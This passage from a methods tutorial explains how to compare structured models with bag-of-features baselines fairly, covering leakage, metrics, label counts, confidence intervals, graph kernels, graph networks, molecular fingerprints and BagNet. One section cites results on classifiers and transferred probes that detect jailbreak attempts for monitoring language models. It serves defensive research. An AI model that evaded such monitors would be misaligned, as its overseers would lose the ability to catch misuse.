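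3. Assign whole groups to training, validation or test, keeping the mix of labels similar where possible.

The validation items need the same grouping, or tuning will favor settings that memorize authors or projects. A grouped split is unnecessary if the model will only be used on work by authors in its training data, since recognizing them is then useful.

Splitting data by one property can leave the training and test sets sharing others. In the thermal comfort study, no person appeared in both sets, but within each dataset everyone worked in the same city or even the same building during the same months. A model could learn about the weather people shared instead of their preferences. The inputs also included the row number, which revealed the time of year. Hirsch and colleagues removed the row number and recommend testing on a later period, with a gap after the training period, but they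 didn't use such a split in their own replication.

A leak doesn't always help the simpler model, either. KGIN's developers published a split of music-listening data in which the training and test data overlapped for 17,290 of 23,566 users. When Shehzad and colleagues ran KGIN on it, recall was more than twice the published figure. The nearest-neighbor baseline doesn't seem to have benefited, since it scored 0.182 on that split and 0.234 on a corrected one.

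Preprocessing can also leak information from the test data, so Medeiros and colleagues computed their TF-IDF weights from the training folds alone. Including the test documents would usually make little difference to these weights, but using them to choose the features that best predict the label is much riskier, because among thousands of words some will match the test labels by chance. A baseline that uses only the ten most predictive words must therefore choose them using only the training data. Training on folds of the test set, discussed in a later section, needs the same precautions within each fold.

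### What the metric counts

Two models can tie on one metric but not on another. In *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tried to infer from a mouse's brain activity what it was looking at. On each trial, the mouse saw images of varying contrast on its left and right, or nothing, with 16 combinations of contrasts in total.

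The structured predictor is a network that forecasts each neuron's firing from the previous 500 milliseconds, followed by a linear classifier that takes the forecasts as input. One baseline is a linear classifier that takes the number of times each neuron fired in those 500 milliseconds. This baseline is a bag of features because the counts omit the order of the firings.

The mouse saw nothing on 26.1% of the test trials, so a classifier that always answers "nothing" gets 26.1% accuracy. Minnick and colleagues therefore trained each classifier both with the default method, which weights all trials equally, and with class-balanced training, which gives more weight to trials from rare classes. They also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

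| Training | Metric | Forecasts | Firing totals | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Accuracy | 38.3% | 35.4% | +2.9 |
| Default | Balanced accuracy | 18.7% | 16.9% | +1.8 |
| Class-balanced | Accuracy | 35.3% | 35.5% | −0.2 |
| Class-balanced | Balanced accuracy | 19.4% | 17.5% | +1.9 |

Class-balanced training eliminates the forecasts' 2.9-point lead in accuracy but leaves them a 1.9-point lead in balanced accuracy. With class-balanced training, the forecasts' published accuracy is 2.7 points higher on trials with an image. For the overall accuracies to be nearly equal, it must be about 8 points lower on trials without one. Balanced accuracy is the better metric if the claim is that the forecasts help to distinguish contrasts.

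The lead is still uncertain because the table comes from one of three training runs, the one that happened to have the highest default accuracy. Default accuracy averaged 37.6% over all three runs, which reduces the default lead to about 2 points.

The same study also shows why both methods should get the same span of input and be trained on the same task. When the task was to say which side had the higher contrast, the forecasts scored 66.1%, and a baseline that used only 50 milliseconds of firing scored 49.8%. Giving the baseline the same 500 milliseconds as the forecasts raised its score to 60.5%, which removed about two thirds of the gap. An earlier analysis had wrongly found that the forecasts did no better than the baseline on this task, because it trained the baseline to choose a side directly but derived the forecasts' answers from a 16-way classifier. When both were trained to choose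 a side, the forecasts did better.

Researchers often handle rare labels by undersampling, which means discarding most of the common class. Undersampling the test data too changes what the scores mean. Medeiros and colleagues had 91 flaky tests and 22,349 stable ones, and they kept only 91 stable tests at a time for both training and testing. The two classes were then the same size, so a baseline that always predicts the more common label had none to pick. Its F1 was 0.13, with a precision of 0.10 and a recall of 0.20, which are exactly the averages it would get by answering "flaky" in one fold out of five and "stable" in the other four.

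Medeiros and colleagues recognize that these figures are meaningless. A more useful baseline labels every test flaky, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on balanced data. Their rule of flagging any test that contains one of ten telltale words scored lower, at 0.64. The best classifier's 0.86 is still well above the new baseline, but the margin is 0.19 instead of 0.73.

Balanced test data also hide how many alarms would be false in practice. If π is the share of positives, r the recall and f the share of negatives that the model wrongly flags, then

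precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The best classifier had a recall of 0.82 and wrongly flagged about 8% of stable tests. Its precision would be about 0.91 if flaky and stable tests were equally common. At the natural rate of 0.4% flaky tests, the expected precision is about 0.04, and Medeiros and colleagues measured 0.041. Catching 15 flaky tests would mean checking 374 false alarms. AUROC barely changed, at 0.947, so the classifier remains useful for deciding which tests to examine first. Undersampling the training data can be reasonable, but the evaluation data should keep the natural class mix unless the metric doesn't depend on it.

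**Averaging over classes.** The thermal comfort models were originally scored by micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when each item has one label. Hirsch and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer did about as well as the models on that metric. Macro F1 gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, the best group of models had a median macro F1 of only 0.31, while guessing in proportion to how often each answer occurs scored 0.39. This macro F1 comparison isn't quite fair, though, because of an issue with the labels.

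### The label budget

The guessing baseline estimated its proportions from ten labels. Hirsch and colleagues describe it as a per-person baseline, so these seem to have been ten of each worker's own answers. Some of the thermal comfort models can work with a single answer from a new person, and others need none. Ten answers reveal a lot about someone who almost always wants no change, so the baseline may have outperformed the models partly because it used more labels from each person.

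More often, it is the count baseline that has too few labels. It has to learn from scratch which words matter, and a rare word may not occur at all in a small training set. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, measured the AUROC of TF-IDF classifiers with different numbers of labels:

| Training labels | Toxicity | Sentiment | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.542 | 0.842 |
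| 100 | 0.740 | 0.614 | 0.934 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.710 | 0.967 |
| All | 0.904 | 0.845 | 0.982 |

For toxicity, "all" means about 5,082 labels. About 7.5% of the texts are toxic, so 500 labels include 38 toxic examples, compared with 383 in the full set. The number of examples of the rarer class is often more informative than the total. Detecting jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules, takes far fewer labels because the attempts share distinctive words.

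Lee and Kondor compare these classifiers with a probe trained on one language model and transferred to another. On toxicity, the transferred probe scores 0.952 without any labels for the new model, which is 0.116 above a baseline trained on 500 labels but only 0.048 above one trained on all of them. The baseline with all the labels is the fairer comparison because the original probe also needed labeled texts, and a word-count classifier could train on the same texts and work equally well for any language model being monitored. With all the labels, TF-IDF beats the transferred probe on jailbreaking (0.982 to 0.934) but clearly loses on sentiment.

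Reporting scores at several training sizes is better than reporting them at one. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), which classifies descriptions by ten emotions, does this for its probe. The probe gets 58.7% with 80 examples per emotion and 63.6% with 320. A TF-IDF baseline trained on the full set gets 54.6%, so the probe scores higher even with a quarter of the data. A modest shortage of labels is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Testing the baseline at several sizes too would show whether it was catching up with the probe as the data grew.

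### Prior knowledge from pretraining

Even with equal labels, a pretrained model starts with an advantage. Suppose the training reviews include "dreadful" but never "appalling". A count model learns nothing about "appalling", while a pretrained model already represents the two words similarly and can apply what it learned about one to the other. It could therefore outscore the count model without using word order.

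To separate this advantage from the benefit of structure, one can add a baseline built from frozen pretrained word embeddings. These are lists of numbers, fixed before the task begins, that tend to be similar for words with similar uses. If v_w is the embedding of word w, n_w is its count and N is the length of the text, the baseline receives the average

e = (1/N) Σ n_w v_w

and trains an ordinary classifier on it. Shuffling the words doesn't change e, so this baseline is still blind to order.

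The embeddings must not depend on the surrounding words. Most language models look up a fixed embedding for each token, then mix in context layer by layer. Averages of the later layers' outputs can carry information about word order, so they are unsuitable here.

*From Encoding to Generation* includes a baseline of this sort, a probe on the model's initial token embeddings. It gets 54.5%, nearly the same as TF-IDF, while the probe on layer 11 gets 63.6%. On this task, prior knowledge of individual words seems to add little beyond word counts, and the gain of about 9 points comes from the later layers. Some of that gain could still reflect other prior knowledge, such as which words tend to occur together, rather than the use of word order. Running the same model on shuffled text would help separate the two, though the problem of unfamiliar input described earlier still applies.

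Pretraining can also expose a model to the test items. In the mouse study, the forecasting network trained on most of each recording, and its developers chose the test trials by a separate random split. The network had therefore probably trained on the brain activity from many test trials, though not on the labels. The baseline had no such access. The comparison would be more equal if the baseline used features learned from the same unlabeled recordings, or if the network's training excluded the test trials.

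### How large the gap is

Suppose the structured predictor and the baseline answer the same 1,000 test items. Only the structured predictor is right on 60 of them, and only the baseline is right on 40. They are both right or both wrong on the other 900, so those items don't affect the accuracy gap, which is (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2.0 percentage points.

McNemar's test asks how surprising this would be if the models were equally accurate. Each of the 100 disagreements would then be like a coin flip. The difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √(60 + 40) = 10, so

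z = (60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2.0

and the two-sided p-value is 0.046. An exact calculation with coin flips gives 0.057, so the result is right on the usual borderline of 0.05.

A confidence interval is more useful because it also indicates how large the gap might be. With b = 60, c = 40 and n = 1,000, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √99.6 / 1,000 = 0.00998

or about 1.00 percentage point. The 95% interval is 2.0 ± 1.96 × 0.998, which runs from about 0.04 to 3.96 points.

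This paired calculation requires knowing which items each model got right. If a paper reported only accuracies of 90% and 88%, and someone treated them as results from two separate test sets, the interval for the difference would be −0.7 to 4.7 points. Publishing the individual predictions lets others do the paired calculation.

To interpret the interval, researchers should choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before the comparison. With a margin of 3 points, the predictors count as tied only if the whole interval lies between −3 and 3, and the difference counts as large enough to matter only if the whole interval lies above 3 or below −3. The interval from 0.04 to 3.96 meets neither condition. The structured predictor is probably a little better, but there isn't enough data to tell whether the difference matters.

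A common mistake is to call two models tied because their scores are "not significantly different". A small test set can make almost any two models look tied in that sense. Here is the same 2-point gap, with the same rate of disagreement, on test sets of different sizes:

| Test items | Only structured right | Only baseline right | z | 95% interval (points) | With a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
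| 100 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | −4.2 to 8.2 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.04 to 3.96 | Undecided |
| 10,000 | 600 | 400 | 6.3 | 1.4 to 2.6 | Tie |

A 2-point difference isn't significant with 100 items, but the structured predictor could easily be 5 points better. With 10,000 items, the same difference is highly significant and still too small to matter. For it to count as a tie under this margin, the confidence interval has to extend less than 1 point on either side, which takes about 3,800 items.

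The right margin depends on how the result will be used. If a structured predictor costs ten times as much to run as the baseline, a 1-point gain may not justify using it. Because the choice of margin is partly a judgment, researchers should make it before anyone sees the scores.

McNemar's test applies to accuracy. For F1, AUROC or balanced accuracy, the bootstrap is easier. It draws a new test set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and records the gap between the two models' scores on it. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps give a 95% confidence interval. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses this method on 2,474 prompts from three sources and keeps the number from each source fixed in every draw, so that the mix of easy and hard prompts doesn't vary.

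Both methods assume that test items are independent. If several items come from one author, the bootstrap should resample authors, keeping each author's items together. The mouse study has a more extreme case in data from a second group of experiments, where it evaluates 458,295 time slices from only 7,651 trials, or about 60 per trial. If all the slices in a trial were right or wrong together, treating them as independent would make the interval nearly eight times too narrow.

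**Repeated training.** These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs. Researchers can measure it by training with different random seeds, but more runs can't make up for a small dataset. Medeiros and colleagues drew 30 sets of stable tests and report intervals of at most ±0.02 around their average scores. Every draw reused the same 91 flaky tests, so the scores could vary more with new flaky tests.

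### Reporting checklist

- The structure in the claim, what φ keeps and what else it discards.
- The number of training labels for each model, including examples of the rarest class, and any pretraining or unlabeled data.
- How the split groups related items, and how the researchers searched for near-duplicates.
- The settings tried for each model, the number of tries and the validation data used to choose among them.
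- The metric and the reason for it, with the scores of constant baselines on the same test items.
- The margin, and when the researchers fixed it.
- The gap with its paired confidence interval, the number of items that only one model got right and the variation between training runs.
- The individual predictions of both models.

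## When the claim is about arrangement: images, graphs and code

Outside text, it is often impossible to remove an input's arrangement without removing other information too. Many baselines for graphs and images keep some of the arrangement, and what we can conclude from their scores depends on how much they keep.

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are usually atoms and the edges are chemical bonds, and a typical task is to predict whether the molecule is toxic. Nodes often have labels, such as "carbon", and counting these labels gives a bag of features that ignores the edges. Ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, so a baseline on atom counts must give both the same answer, even though ethanol is the alcohol in drinks and dimethyl ether is a gas.

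### Random walks that stop after one step

A graph kernel is a formula for how similar two graphs are, which a classifier can use to label a new graph by its similarity to the training graphs. Random-walk kernels count matching walks, which are routes along the edges of each graph that pass through the same labels in the same order. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2015) showed in *Halting in Random Walk Kernels* that the most popular version of these kernels can depend on almost nothing but label counts, even though long walks should reflect a lot about how a graph is connected.

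The calculation uses a "product graph" of the two graphs being compared. It has one node for every pair of nodes with the same label, one from each graph, and an edge between two pairs wherever both graphs have a matching edge. Each walk in the product graph then corresponds to one pair of matching walks. If A is the product graph's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every two nodes with an edge between them and a 0 elsewhere, the entries of Aᵏ add up to the number of matching walks of length k. The kernel is

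K(G, G′) = Σₖ λᵏ · (sum of the entries of Aᵏ), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

The number of walks usually grows with their length, so λ has to be small enough to keep the total finite. Setting λ below 1/Δ is sufficient, where Δ is the largest number of neighbors of any node in the product graph.

The first two terms only compare counts. A walk of length 0 is a single node, so the k = 0 term is the number of node pairs with the same label. If one molecule has two carbons and one oxygen and another has three carbons and two oxygens, this term is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The k = 1 term counts pairs of edges that have the same label and the same labels at their two ends. Only the terms from k = 2 onward depend on how edges connect to one another.

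Suppose the product graph has N nodes with 4 neighbors each, so it has N × 4ᵏ walks of length k. With λ = 0.2, the kernel is N(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5N, and 64% of it comes from walks of two or more steps. But λ must be the same for every pair of graphs in the dataset. If the nodes in another pair's product graph have 100 neighbors each, λ must be below 0.01. The first pair's kernel is then about N(1 + 0.04 + 0.0016 + …), and walks of two or more steps contribute less than 0.2% of it.

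Sugiyama and Borgwardt call this "halting", because the kernel is nearly the same as if the walks stopped after one step. They prove that the longer walks add at most N(λΔ)²/(1 − λΔ) to the kernel, a bound that shrinks to zero as λ does.

They tested the kernel on ENZYMES, a collection of proteins, and on NCI1 and NCI109, two collections of chemical compounds. It was about as accurate as a kernel that only compares histograms of node and edge labels when λ was below about 0.001, and clearly more accurate when λ was near its maximum. Halting can therefore be avoided on these datasets, where nodes have few neighbors. When they added random edges to the graphs, the maximum λ fell and the kernel's accuracy soon dropped to that of the histograms. People often set λ low anyway, because they may later have to classify graphs with more edges.

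The mathematics shows that the kernel computes almost the same numbers as the histograms, so this tie shows how the predictor works, which most ties between a structured predictor and a baseline don't. As a remedy, Sugiyama and Borgwardt recommend fixed-length walks without downweighting, for which accuracy improved with length up to four or five steps. They also recommend always running the histogram baselines.

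Accuracy also depends on the classifier used on those histograms. The simplest histogram kernels are linear, but a Gaussian kernel can learn rules about combinations of counts. It clearly beat the linear kernels on all three datasets, and on ENZYMES it was as accurate as the random-walk kernels. The random-walk kernels' lead over linear histogram kernels on ENZYMES is therefore poor evidence that longer walks are useful there.

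### Graph networks against baselines without edges

Graph neural networks have largely replaced kernels. A typical network gives each node a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using its neighbors' lists. After three rounds, a node's list can therefore reflect nodes three edges away. The network then pools the lists, for example by adding them up, and uses the result to classify the whole graph.

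Errica, Podda and colleagues (2019), in *A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification*, retested five of these networks on nine datasets because they didn't trust the published scores. For example, the developers of one network, GIN, had reported its accuracy on the validation data instead of on separate test data. The new protocol had three steps:

1. Split each dataset into ten folds and use each fold in turn as the test set.
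2. Choose each model's settings on a tenth of the remaining data, from a grid of 32 to 72 combinations.
3. Train the model three times with those settings and average its test scores.

Every model used the same splits and node features. The whole study took more than 47,000 training runs.

The baselines had no access to the edges. For three of the four chemical datasets, the baseline summed the node features, which gives a count of each node type, and passed the counts to a small neural network. Nodes in ENZYMES have 18 additional numerical features, so there the baseline passed each node separately through a small network, then summed the outputs and classified the result.

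| Dataset | Baseline without edges | Best graph network | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D&D | 78.4% | 76.6% | −1.8 |
| PROTEINS | 75.8% | 73.7% | −2.1 |
| ENZYMES | 65.2% | 59.6% | −5.6 |
| NCI1 | 69.8% | 80.0% | +10.2 |

None of the five networks beat the baseline on D&D, PROTEINS or ENZYMES, which are all collections of proteins. The comparison slightly favors the networks, since it uses the best of the five by test score. Accuracy varied by about 3 to 6 points from fold to fold, so the smaller gaps don't show that using edges hurts accuracy. But an improvement of a point or two on these datasets gives little reason to credit the edges.

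On NCI1, all five networks beat the baseline by at least 6 points. Errica and colleagues also tried to overfit the baseline to the NCI1 training data, using 10,000 hidden units and no regularization. It reached only about 67% training accuracy, while GIN reached nearly 100%. They take this as a sign of how much structure helps fit the data. But 67% can't be the limit that atom counts impose, because the tuned baseline scored higher than that on held-out molecules. The oversized network was probably also hard to train.

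The researchers give two possible explanations for why a graph network might do no better than the baseline: the task doesn't need the edges, or the network fails to use them properly. For the protein datasets they favor the second, because chemists know that a molecule's structure affects its properties. That is reasonable, but the scores fit either explanation. Even if structure affects a property, the edges in a particular dataset may add little to the information in the node features.

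The five social network datasets have no node features. In REDDIT-BINARY, each graph represents an online discussion, with users as nodes and an edge between two users if one replied to the other. The task is to tell question-and-answer communities from discussion communities. Errica and colleagues first gave every node the same constant feature. Because the baseline adds up node features, this version uses only the number of nodes in the graph. They then gave every model each node's degree (its number of edges).

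| Dataset | Baseline with size only | Baseline with degrees | Best network with degrees | Gap with degrees (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | 50.7% | 70.8% | 71.2% | +0.4 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 36.1% | 49.1% | 48.5% | −0.6 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 72.1% | 82.2% | 89.9% | +7.7 |
| REDDIT-5K | 35.1% | 52.2% | 56.1% | +3.9 |
| COLLAB | 55.0% | 70.2% | 75.6% | +5.4 |

On IMDB-BINARY, the best network without degree features scored 69.9%, 19 points above the size-only baseline. A baseline given only the number of edges at each node does just as well, so the 19-point lead need not come from a sophisticated use of structure. On the two REDDIT datasets and COLLAB, the best network still beats the baseline with degrees by 4 to 8 points, so these results are better evidence that networks use how the nodes are connected.

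A baseline that includes node degrees uses some information about edges, since computing a degree requires counting them. It does not use information about which nodes the edges join. It can therefore test whether a network uses the pattern of connections, but not whether the network uses edges at all.

### Degree histograms

Cai and Wang (2018), in *A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification*, had already built a stronger baseline from degrees. It computes five numbers for each node: the node's degree, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of its neighbors' degrees. It then makes a histogram of each number over the graph and passes the histograms to a standard classifier. This keeps more structure than a list of degrees, because it records whether well-connected nodes tend to have well-connected neighbors.

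On six social datasets, the baseline averaged 66.6%, compared with 66.3% for the best graph kernel that had results on all six. It was within about 2.5 points of GIN wherever both had scores. Cai and Wang blame the datasets more than the algorithms for graph networks not doing clearly better, and they say their results don't justify dismissing any existing method. The baseline was much less competitive on chemical datasets with informative node labels, which it ignores. On NCI1, for example, it scored 73.0%, while the best kernel scored 86.1%. Adding the distances between all pairs of nodes improved the baseline by about 2 points on the larger chemical datasets, so it had been missing some useful information about the graph as a whole.

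Cai and Wang took the other methods' scores from published papers, so the methods weren't all tested under the same conditions. In *Strengthening structural baselines for graph classification using Local Topological Profile*, Adamczyk and Czech (2023) say the original evaluation lacked separate test sets. They reran the baseline with such sets, under the protocol of Errica and colleagues.

| Dataset | Degree histograms, original | Degree histograms, rerun | GIN, original | GIN, rerun |
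|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB | 78.1% | 75.7% | 80.2% | 75.6% |
| IMDB-BINARY | 75.4% | 71.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| IMDB-MULTI | 50.0% | 49.0% | 52.3% | 48.5% |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 92.1% | 89.6% | 92.4% | 89.9% |
| REDDIT-5K | 55.9% | 51.9% | 57.5% | 56.1% |

Both methods lost accuracy under the stricter protocol. They scored within half a point of each other on every dataset except REDDIT-5K, where GIN led by 4.2 points. The comparison between them was therefore more robust than either set of scores.

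The rerun figures for the baseline come from a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on histograms of unscaled degrees. When Adamczyk and Czech instead scaled the degrees within each graph, the random forest scored only 65.9% on IMDB-BINARY, and the original kind of classifier scored 64.3%. They seem to have chosen unscaled degrees by comparing accuracies on these same datasets, so the rerun figures may be a little too high.

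They then added three measures of how each edge fits into the graph, such as how many of the shortest paths between nodes run along it. This raised the accuracy on COLLAB to 79.4%, above GIN's 75.6%. The result shows that the task doesn't require a neural network, but it may still require structure, because the improved baseline uses a lot of structure and no node features. On D&D, PROTEINS and ENZYMES, the improved baseline still scored below the baseline that has no edges.

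### Newer tests on graphs and molecules

As with shuffled text, training the same network with and without the structure is a cleaner test. *Position* (2025), which warns that poor benchmarks will make graph learning irrelevant, compares training on real graphs with training on a fixed pattern of connections unrelated to the data. The fixed pattern matched or beat the real edges in five of nine experiments on OGB, a popular collection of graph benchmarks. On one set of molecules, the best result came from a network with no edges.

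A network might do well with meaningless edges because they still let it mix information from different nodes, so the fixed pattern is a fairer control than deleting the edges. In the other four experiments, the network did better with the real edges, so the result doesn't extend to all graph benchmarks.

*Graph Label Alignment* (Akula, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) runs two restricted baselines on each dataset. One receives only the average of the node features, and the other receives only 48 numbers that describe the edges, such as the spread of degrees. If either baseline predicts the labels well, graph networks tend to do well on that dataset too, and their scores may be weak evidence that they can combine the two kinds of information.

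The features-only baseline still gets some information about the edges from counts of atom types, because an atom's type partly determines how many bonds it can form. Akula and colleagues accept this and claim only to measure how much of the label each view can predict. They also warn that low scores for both baselines could mean that the label depends on how features and edges combine, but could equally mean that the labels are noisy or the baselines are too weak.

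They built a synthetic task called Twins to isolate the first possibility. Every class has the same distribution of edges, and each graph's nodes are split evenly among three types. In one class the types are scattered at random, while in another they depend on a node's position, so that the most central third of the nodes might all be one type. The classes differ only in how types match positions, so both restricted baselines score close to chance.

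The standard graph networks in the study were also close to chance. Someone who ran only the baseline comparison on Twins would see the networks score about the same as the baseline, and might conclude that arrangement doesn't matter in a dataset where it is the only thing that matters. Akula and colleagues suspect that the cause is pooling, which merges all the nodes into one summary and can discard the information about which features went with which positions.

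**Molecular fingerprints.** Chemists have long described molecules by counting small fragments. The most popular method, ECFP, works as follows:

1. Take each atom together with the atoms and bonds immediately around it.
2. Convert each of these fragments into a number that identifies it.
3. Use that number to assign the fragment to a position in a list of fixed length.
4. Count how many fragments fall in each position.

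The result is a bag of fragments, much as n-gram counts are a bag of short phrases. It discards each fragment's position in the molecule but keeps the arrangement of atoms within the fragment. ECFP can therefore distinguish ethanol, whose oxygen is bonded to one carbon, from dimethyl ether, whose oxygen is bonded to two.

In *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025) compared 24 pretrained neural networks with four kinds of fingerprint on 25 datasets. The networks included graph networks and models that take molecules written as text. The researchers used each network's description of a molecule without further training, and gave each of the 28 descriptions to the same three kinds of classifier with the same tuning. They split the data by scaffold, the core framework of a molecule, so that the test molecules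 would differ substantially from the training ones.

Only one network, CheMeleon, ranked above the ECFP counts. In a test on other datasets, neither had a clear advantage. CheMeleon's developers trained it to predict a large set of standard chemical descriptors, so even the strongest network learned from features that chemists designed by hand.

The comparison gave the networks some advantages. They had been pretrained on large collections of molecules, and where a network came in several sizes, Praski and colleagues used the one that ranked best. But they didn't fine-tune the networks by training them further on each task. They explain that fine-tuning easily overfits on small chemical datasets, and that they wanted to test what the networks had learned in pretraining. The results therefore apply to the descriptions of molecules that the pretrained networks produce, not to what the networks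 could do after fine-tuning.

Arrangement does matter in chemistry. On NCI1, graph networks won by a wide margin against a baseline that had only atom counts. But the fingerprint results suggest that the arrangement of atoms within small fragments is enough to match most of these networks.

### Images made of small patches

A photograph of a dog shows the dog's overall shape, but also patches of fur, an eye and a nose. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) asked how well a model can recognize objects from such patches without knowing where they are. They used ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs in which a model has to name the object shown.

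Their model, BagNet, is a modified version of ResNet-50, a standard image network. It classifies an image of 224 × 224 pixels in four steps:

1. Take every small patch of q × q pixels, including overlapping ones, and compute 2,048 features from each patch alone.
2. Apply the same linear classifier to each patch to get a score for every class. These scores are the patch's evidence.
3. Average the evidence over all patches.
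4. Convert the averages into probabilities.

For class c, the total evidence is

s_c = (1/P) Σₚ w_c · f(xₚ)

where P is the number of patches, f(xₚ) is the list of features from patch p and w_c contains the weights for class c. An average doesn't depend on order, so moving the patches around would not change the answer. No patch can affect how the model scores another, either. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, five loose wheels are more evidence of a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

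They report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses:

| Model | Share of the image in one patch | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier bag-of-features models | varies | up to 75% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixels | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixels | 2.2% | 87.6% |

The BagNet with 17-pixel patches matches AlexNet, an early deep network, on ImageNet. For comparison, VGG-16, a later standard network, scored 90.1%. Most ImageNet images can therefore be classified without knowing how their distant parts relate.

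Because the evidence is a simple average, researchers can trace each decision to particular patches, and some of those decisions rely on obvious shortcuts. BagNet often identifies a tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch tench often pose for photos holding them. It identifies books partly by the text on their covers, so it sometimes mistakes a T-shirt with writing on it for a book.

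The BagNet baseline tests whether large-scale arrangement is necessary for a high score. BagNet can still use small shapes as well as textures, because a patch of 33×33 pixels can contain a whole eye or beak, so its high score doesn't mean that shape is irrelevant. Separating texture from local shape would require a different φ that scrambles the pixels within each patch.

Brendel and Bethge ran several tests directly on ordinary networks to see whether they work this way, which makes their study more informative than a comparison of scores.

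One test used a texture-synthesis program to scramble images while keeping the statistics of their local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although the scrambled objects were much harder for people to recognize. The program matches statistics of a network's hidden layers, so it probably preserves the information that VGG-16 relies on. The program doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, two newer families of networks, and the reasons aren't fully understood.

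Another test measured whether distant parts of an image interact. Suppose hiding a bicycle's front wheel lowers the evidence for "bicycle" by 2 and hiding its saddle lowers it by 1. If the network adds up separate pieces of evidence, hiding both should lower it by 3. In VGG-16, the effects of hiding parts more than about 30 pixels apart came close to adding up. Deeper and more accurate networks had stronger interactions.

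The researchers also hid the parts of each image that mattered most to BagNet, then measured how much probability other networks still assigned to their original answer. For comparison, they hid the parts chosen by standard methods that inspect the network being tested. The figures below are the average probability left after hiding 100 small squares, about an eighth of the image. Lower figures mean the hidden parts mattered more.

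| Network | Parts chosen by BagNet (17 pixels) | Parts chosen by the best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.151 | 0.162 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.379 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.371 | 0.479 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.326 | 0.423 |

BagNet identified the regions that matter to other networks better than methods with full access to those networks. This suggests that all of these networks rely heavily on the same regions as BagNet, but they might also use how the regions are arranged. For example, a face matters both to a model that recognizes eyes separately and to one that uses their positions.

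The evidence that VGG-16 resembles a bag of features is quite strong, but it gets weaker for deeper networks. Brendel and Bethge conclude that many ImageNet networks follow a similar strategy "at least in part". They suggest that this might explain why networks trained on photographs do badly on cartoons, which lack the familiar textures, but their study doesn't test that explanation.

### Word counts in code

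The order of statements matters in a program, since checking the size of an input is useless if the input has already overflowed a buffer. The word-count classifier of Risse and colleagues ignores this order. It uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares its F1 with the best published results and with the F1 of a program that labels every function "vulnerable", calculated with the earlier formula 2p/(1 + p).

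| Dataset | Share labeled vulnerable | Always "vulnerable" | Word counts | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

The F1 comparison on Devign is nearly worthless as evidence about either the word-count classifier, which scores 0.62, or the best published system, which scores 0.68. If the test data have the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset (47.9%), labeling every function "vulnerable" gives an F1 of 2 × 0.479/1.479 = 0.65, which is higher than the word-count classifier's score and only 0.03 below the best system's.

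Accuracy is more informative here because the classes are nearly balanced. Always answering "secure" is right 52.1% of the time, the word-count classifier is right 63.2% of the time, and the best published system is right 67.6% of the time. The word-count classifier has therefore learned something, and it achieves about 70% of the best system's improvement over a constant answer. Its F1 is low because it misses some vulnerable functions, while a program that flags everything misses none. The best F1 and the best accuracy come from different published systems, so the two comparisons don't describe the same model.

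On DiverseVul, the word counts barely beat the constant answer and are far behind the best system. Risse and colleagues suggest that this dataset may contain fewer cues for a model to exploit, but say this isn't proven. A badly chosen threshold can also produce a low F1 when positives are rare, and AUROC would help rule that out. As it stands, the result doesn't support the claim that word counts can solve DiverseVul.

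The same study has stronger evidence that high scores on these datasets don't reflect an ability to find flaws. Two security researchers spent more than 150 hours checking 100 functions labeled "vulnerable" from each dataset. Only 39 of those from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul were actually vulnerable. Many of the others had the label because a security patch had changed them, even if only to adapt them to a fix elsewhere.

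A perfect detector of real flaws would therefore score badly on BigVul. It would flag about 39% of the functions labeled "vulnerable", so even with perfect precision its F1 would be about 2 × 0.39/1.39 = 0.56. With a sample of 100, that F1 is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way, but the best published system scores 0.96, so it must be reproducing many wrong labels.

Outside context was needed to judge that each of the 151 truly vulnerable functions was vulnerable. One function, for example, divides by a number it receives from elsewhere in the program. The program crashes if that number is zero, but the function alone isn't enough to tell whether the rest of the program prevents this. The researchers could also invent a context that would make 82 of 90 functions labeled "secure" vulnerable. They agreed on the need for context in 98% of cases before discussing their disagreements, so this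 finding doesn't depend much on who did the labeling.

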